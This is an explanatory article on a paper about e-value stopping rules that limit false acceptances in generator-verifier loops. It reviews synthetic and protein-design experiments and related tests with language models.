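Protein design has no equivalent of Lean. Programs can predict whether a chain of amino acids will fold into the intended shape, but the better ones are slow and the quick ones are less reliable. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (October 2026) describes how a loop can use a quick verifier and still limit how often it accepts a candidate that a slower, better check would reject. Its stopping rule accepts a candidate only if the evidence for it is strong enough, unlike the rule of Wu and colleagues, which weighs the expected gain from another repair.

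The method needs only the verifier's scores and labelled past runs, so it could also work for loops in which a language model writes code or essays. The researchers did not test it on a language model. Their generators are a simulated point that moves around a plane and two models, RFdiffusion and Proteina, that produce three-dimensional protein structures.

### Why a fixed threshold gives no known error rate

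Suppose a designer tests designs made without feedback, finds that 5 percent of the incorrect ones score above 150, and sets the acceptance threshold at 150. Once the generator builds on its earlier high-scoring designs, its incorrect designs score higher too, and perhaps 30 percent of them pass by round 20. The designer can't detect this increase from the scores alone.

Repeated attempts increase the risk of a false acceptance, as they do with weak test suites. Cho and Sun (2026) prove in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?* that this risk builds up even if the errors are not independent, as long as every round has some minimum chance of a false acceptance.

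### Comparing a score with past mistakes

The method starts with a log of complete past runs of the same loop. For every round, the log contains the verifier's score and whether the better check labeled the output correct or incorrect. When a new run reaches round 20, the loop compares the new score with the round 20 scores from past runs. The generator had also received 19 rounds of feedback in those runs, so the comparison accounts for the way feedback raises scores.

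The result is an e-value, a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the candidate is incorrect. An incorrect candidate can reach an e-value of 100 at most 1 percent of the time, because otherwise the average would exceed 1. The imaginary stake in PACE, the sequential test for rewritten instructions, works on the same principle.

To calculate the e-value, the loop first estimates a ratio L for each score, which is how much more common that score is among correct candidates than among incorrect ones. If the log has n incorrect candidates for that round, the new candidate's e-value is

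E = (n + 1) × L(new) / (L(new) + sum of L over the n incorrect candidates)

The formula describes a bet in which the new score is shuffled in with the n old ones and a bettor divides a stake of 1 among the n + 1 positions in proportion to L. The bet pays n + 1 times the amount placed on the new score's position. If the new candidate is incorrect, its score comes from the same distribution as the others and is equally likely to be in any position, so the average payout is 1. This holds even if the estimates of L are poor, although poor estimates make correct candidates harder to recognise.

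With 99 past incorrect candidates whose ratios average 1, a new score with a ratio of 20 has an e-value of 100 × 20/119, or about 17. A ratio of 200 gives about 67. The e-value cannot exceed n + 1, which is 100 here.

### What a 10 percent limit covers

The method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected fraction of a run's accepted candidates that are incorrect. If a run accepts four candidates and one is incorrect, the fraction is 25 percent. If a run accepts nothing, the fraction is counted as zero. When the loop returns at most one candidate, the rate is the probability that a run returns an incorrect one.

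The false discovery rate here is the share of all runs that return an incorrect candidate, which differs from the probability that a returned candidate is incorrect. If 100 runs return 20 candidates and 10 of them are incorrect, the false discovery rate is 10 percent, but half of the returned candidates are wrong. Users therefore can't infer much about the accepted candidates from the limit unless they also know how often the loop accepts nothing.

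### Dividing the limit among the rounds

A loop with ten rounds has ten chances to accept an incorrect candidate. Dividing a 10 percent limit evenly gives each round 1 percent, so a first acceptance needs an e-value of at least 1/0.01, or 100. Each round then has at most a 1 percent chance of a false acceptance, and the total chance over ten rounds is at most 10 percent, even if the scores depend on one another.

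Because the e-value cannot exceed n + 1, a round needs at least 99 past incorrect candidates before it can accept a candidate on its own. In practice it needs more, such as 198 when the past ratios average 1 and the new candidate's ratio is 200. A longer loop also needs more past candidates, since 30 rounds raise the required e-value from 100 to 300.

The required e-value falls when several candidates have strong evidence. Two can pass together if each has an e-value of at least 50. The loop would hold a candidate with an e-value of 60 in round 3, but if round 7 produces one with 55, it accepts both. This rule is an online version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for testing many hypotheses at once.

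### Calibrating the budget on past runs

These requirements are often stricter than necessary because they must hold however the rounds depend on one another. The researchers therefore multiply the error budget by a factor chosen using a second set of labelled runs. A factor of 5 would lower the required e-value from 100 to 20. They replay the rule on these runs with each factor and record the highest fraction of incorrect acceptances in each run up to where it stops.

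Conformal risk control, the usual way to choose the factor, selects the largest factor that keeps the average error within the limit after adding one imaginary run with the maximum possible error. With 100 calibration runs, one candidate per run and a 10 percent limit, at most nine runs may return an incorrect candidate, since (9 + 1)/101 is 9.9 percent.

This approach assumes that a larger factor never reduces a run's error, which isn't true here. Suppose a correct candidate has an e-value of 15 in round 2 and an incorrect one has 40 in round 3. A factor of 2.5 sets the requirement at 40, so the loop rejects the correct candidate and returns the incorrect one. A factor of 10 lowers the requirement to 10, so the loop stops in round 2 and returns the correct candidate.

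One remedy, called the envelope, counts this run as wrong at a factor of 2.5 and at every larger factor. This is safe but can force a smaller factor than necessary. The paper's own remedy, the robust core, examines sets of factors and counts each run's worst error across a set, which can't decrease as factors are added. It then picks the largest factor that would qualify whatever errors the new, unlabelled run might make. If no factor qualifies, the loop accepts nothing.

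The resulting limit holds on average over possible calibration sets and new runs, so an unlucky set of 100 calibration runs can lead to a higher error rate. Once the loop uses a calibrated factor, the guarantee no longer depends on the e-values. The same calibration could set a threshold for the raw score, also with a known limit on its error rate. E-values would therefore have an advantage only if they led to more correct acceptances at the same limit, and neither of the paper's two tests of the full method includes that comparison.

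### A verifier that drifts away from the target

The synthetic test simulates a verifier that becomes steadily more misleading. One of ten points on a circle is the hidden target, and a candidate is correct if it lies closer to the target than to any of the other nine. The verifier initially gives a bonus to candidates near the target, but over 50 rounds the bonus moves to a neighbouring point. In each round, the generator draws 12 locations near its current one and tends to choose one with a high score, so it can drift towards the wrong point while its scores stay high.

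The researchers repeated the test 20 times, each time with 100 labelled runs for the e-values, 500 for calibration and 350 for evaluation. With a 10 percent limit, the error rate was 8.2 percent for the robust core and 8.5 percent for the envelope. At higher limits, the robust core used more of the permitted error. The paper does not state how often either method accepted nothing.

Without calibration, the error rate was far below the limit, probably because the loop accepted almost nothing, so the low rate is weak evidence that the uncalibrated rule chooses well. With a 10 percent limit and 50 rounds, accepting a single candidate requires an e-value of 500, but an e-value can be at most 101 with 100 past runs. The loop would instead need five candidates in the same run with e-values of at least 100.

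### The protein experiment

The protein test uses motif scaffolding. The motif is a short piece of protein whose shape matters for its function, and the generator has to design the rest of the protein, the scaffold, to hold the motif in that shape.

Each run has 30 rounds. In the first, the generator proposes eight backbones, which describe the protein's shape but not its amino acids. In later rounds, it makes four from scratch and four by continuing from a half-finished version of the previous winner. A model called ProteinMPNN then suggests eight amino-acid sequences for each backbone, and ESMFold, a relatively quick structure predictor, predicts how each would fold. The highest-scoring of the 64 results becomes the round's candidate. The generator's only feedback is the better starting point that the previous winner provides, and it receives no list of faults.

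After the run, AlphaFold 3, a predictor that takes more compute, labels each round's candidate. The quick score adds up several measurements, while the AlphaFold 3 check requires each one to be good enough. The mismatches are distances between the intended and predicted shapes, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre).

| Measurement | Effect on the quick score | Required by the costly check |
|---|---|---|
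| Mismatch in the motif | −20 per ångström | at most 0.75 |
| Mismatch in the scaffold | −5 per ångström | at most 1.5 |
| Mismatch in the whole backbone | −10 per ångström | no separate rule |
| Confidence in local shape, 0 to 100 | +1 per point | at least 85 |
| Confidence in overall fold, 0 to 1 | +100 times the value | at least 0.80 |

A design with a badly shaped motif can therefore still score well if its confidence is high. A design with confidences of 95 and 0.95, a motif mismatch of 1.5 and other mismatches of 0.5 scores 152.5, while one with confidences of 86 and 0.81 and all mismatches at 0.5 scores 149.5. If AlphaFold 3 gave the same values, the first design would fail and the second would pass. The researchers chose both the weights and the pass marks by judgement.

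They ran 300 loops with each generator. The best score so far, which can't fall, rose quickly at first and then levelled off. To test the stopping method, they held out each run in turn and used 199 of the others for the e-values and 100 for calibration. They set the limit on false acceptances at 5, 10, 15 or 20 percent, and had the loop stop after accepting one, five or ten designs.

The error rate rose with the limit and barely depended on how many designs the loop was allowed to accept. Raising either one also led the loop to accept more designs. The paper plots these results without stating the values, and doesn't report how many runs accepted nothing. It has no baseline for this test, so it does not show whether the method finds more correct designs than a simpler rule with the same error rate.

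The acceptances must have depended heavily on calibration if the researchers spread the budget evenly, as they did in the synthetic test. A single acceptance at a 10 percent limit would then need an e-value of 300 before calibration, but 199 past runs allow at most 200.

The 300 runs also cover only ten tasks, each with 30 combinations of scaffold lengths. A held-out run almost always had other runs of the same task in its log, so the results provide little evidence about performance on an entirely new motif. A limit on the average rate of false acceptances also doesn't limit the rate for each task. A loop that returned a wrong design in every run of one task, and none in the other nine, would still meet a 10 percent limit.

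The ten tasks differ greatly in difficulty. They come from the benchmark introduced in *MotifBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). In that paper, RFdiffusion made 100 designs per task without a feedback loop. No design passed the benchmark's test on three of the ten tasks, while more than 70 percent passed on each of three others.

### A costly check that is also a model

AlphaFold 3's labels are predictions, not laboratory results, so the 10 percent limit in this experiment applies to designs that AlphaFold 3 would reject. It does not guarantee that 90 percent of the designs would fold correctly in a test tube, or that the motif would function.

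Structure predictors can disagree sharply. Zheng and colleagues judged the same RFdiffusion designs with ESMFold and with AlphaFold 2, an earlier version of the compute-intensive predictor. On one of the ten tasks, 31 percent of the designs passed with ESMFold and none passed with AlphaFold 2. On another, 11 percent passed with ESMFold and 24 percent with AlphaFold 2. Without experiments, the researchers could not tell which predictor was wrong.

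Of the 30 experimentally determined structures from which the benchmark's motifs came, 10 failed the test, mostly ones with flexible loops. False acceptances are also possible, because a predictor that has memorised a common motif may predict its shape even when the scaffold would not support it. If both predictors had memorised the same motif, AlphaFold 3 would confirm ESMFold's mistake. Three of the ten tasks reduce this risk by using motifs from proteins with few known relatives.

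### When new runs differ from past ones

The guarantee assumes that new runs come from the same distribution as the logged ones. The generator may exploit the verifier in any way within a run, provided the past runs show the same behaviour. A new generator, a changed scoring formula or a harder mix of tasks breaks the assumption. For example, suppose incorrect designs in round 20 scored about 120 in the logged runs, but those from a new generator score 150. The new designs will look unusually good compared with the old ones, and their e-values can average far more than 1.

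Data that arrive over time often change in this way. The researchers suggest giving more weight to the past runs that most resemble the new one, but combining this with their calibration method remains an open problem. Until that is solved, the safe course after a substantial change is to label new runs. This takes a lot of computation, since each generator's log here required 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions. A user with only a few proteins to design would do better to run AlphaFold 3 on each final candidate. The method makes more sense for a loop that will run thousands of times, or when the better check is a slow laboratory experiment.

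### Related tests with language models

Cho and Sun ran the closest test on a language-model loop. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote ten programs in sequence for each of 178 Python tasks. The verifier was a set of 30 tests, with 70 others held out as a check. Their method compares each program's score with the scores of 170 incorrect programs that had scored well, then multiplies the evidence across rounds.

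The limit applies to how often the loop accepts anything on tasks that it cannot solve reliably. In the experiment, these were the 30 tasks for which none of the ten programs was correct. With a 10 percent limit, the loop accepted nothing on any of them, while a rule that stopped when the scores settled at a high level accepted a program on 23 percent. With the limit, the loop accepted a program on 114 of the other 148 tasks, and all 114 were correct. It returned nothing on 64 of the 178 tasks, or 36 percent.

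One example shows a weakness in multiplying the evidence across rounds. A faulty program for matching patterns in lists scored 0.967 in every round, and each round multiplied the evidence by about 1.185. After ten rounds the evidence had reached 5.5, short of the 10 needed for acceptance. At the same rate, the program would have passed in round 14, although repeating the same mistake adds no evidence of correctness. The protein method avoids this problem because it never multiplies evidence across rounds.

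*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) also uses a ratio of score distributions, but it limits false rejections instead of false acceptances. The method monitors an agent's run and stops it when the scores suggest that the final answer will be wrong. Of the runs that would end in a correct answer, it limits the share stopped by mistake. A system that never stopped a run would meet this limit while letting every wrong answer through. Likewise, a loop that accepts nothing would always meet the protein method's limit on false acceptances.

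E-valuator was tested on two tool-using agents and on Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, it was allowed to stop up to 40 percent of the successful runs. It stopped 31 percent of them and 78 percent of the unsuccessful ones. A threshold on the raw score, calibrated in the same way, stopped 12 percent of the successful runs and 36 percent of the unsuccessful ones. This is some evidence that a ratio of distributions makes better use of the scores than a calibrated threshold does. The protein test did not include this comparison.

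Even good rates of this kind do not limit the share of surviving answers that are wrong. If 60 of 100 runs were heading for a correct answer, about 41 correct and 9 incorrect runs would survive at E-valuator's rates, so 18 percent of the surviving answers would be wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues note that a user can swap the two errors and limit how many unsuccessful runs escape detection, but the share of wrong answers would still depend on how many runs were unsuccessful.
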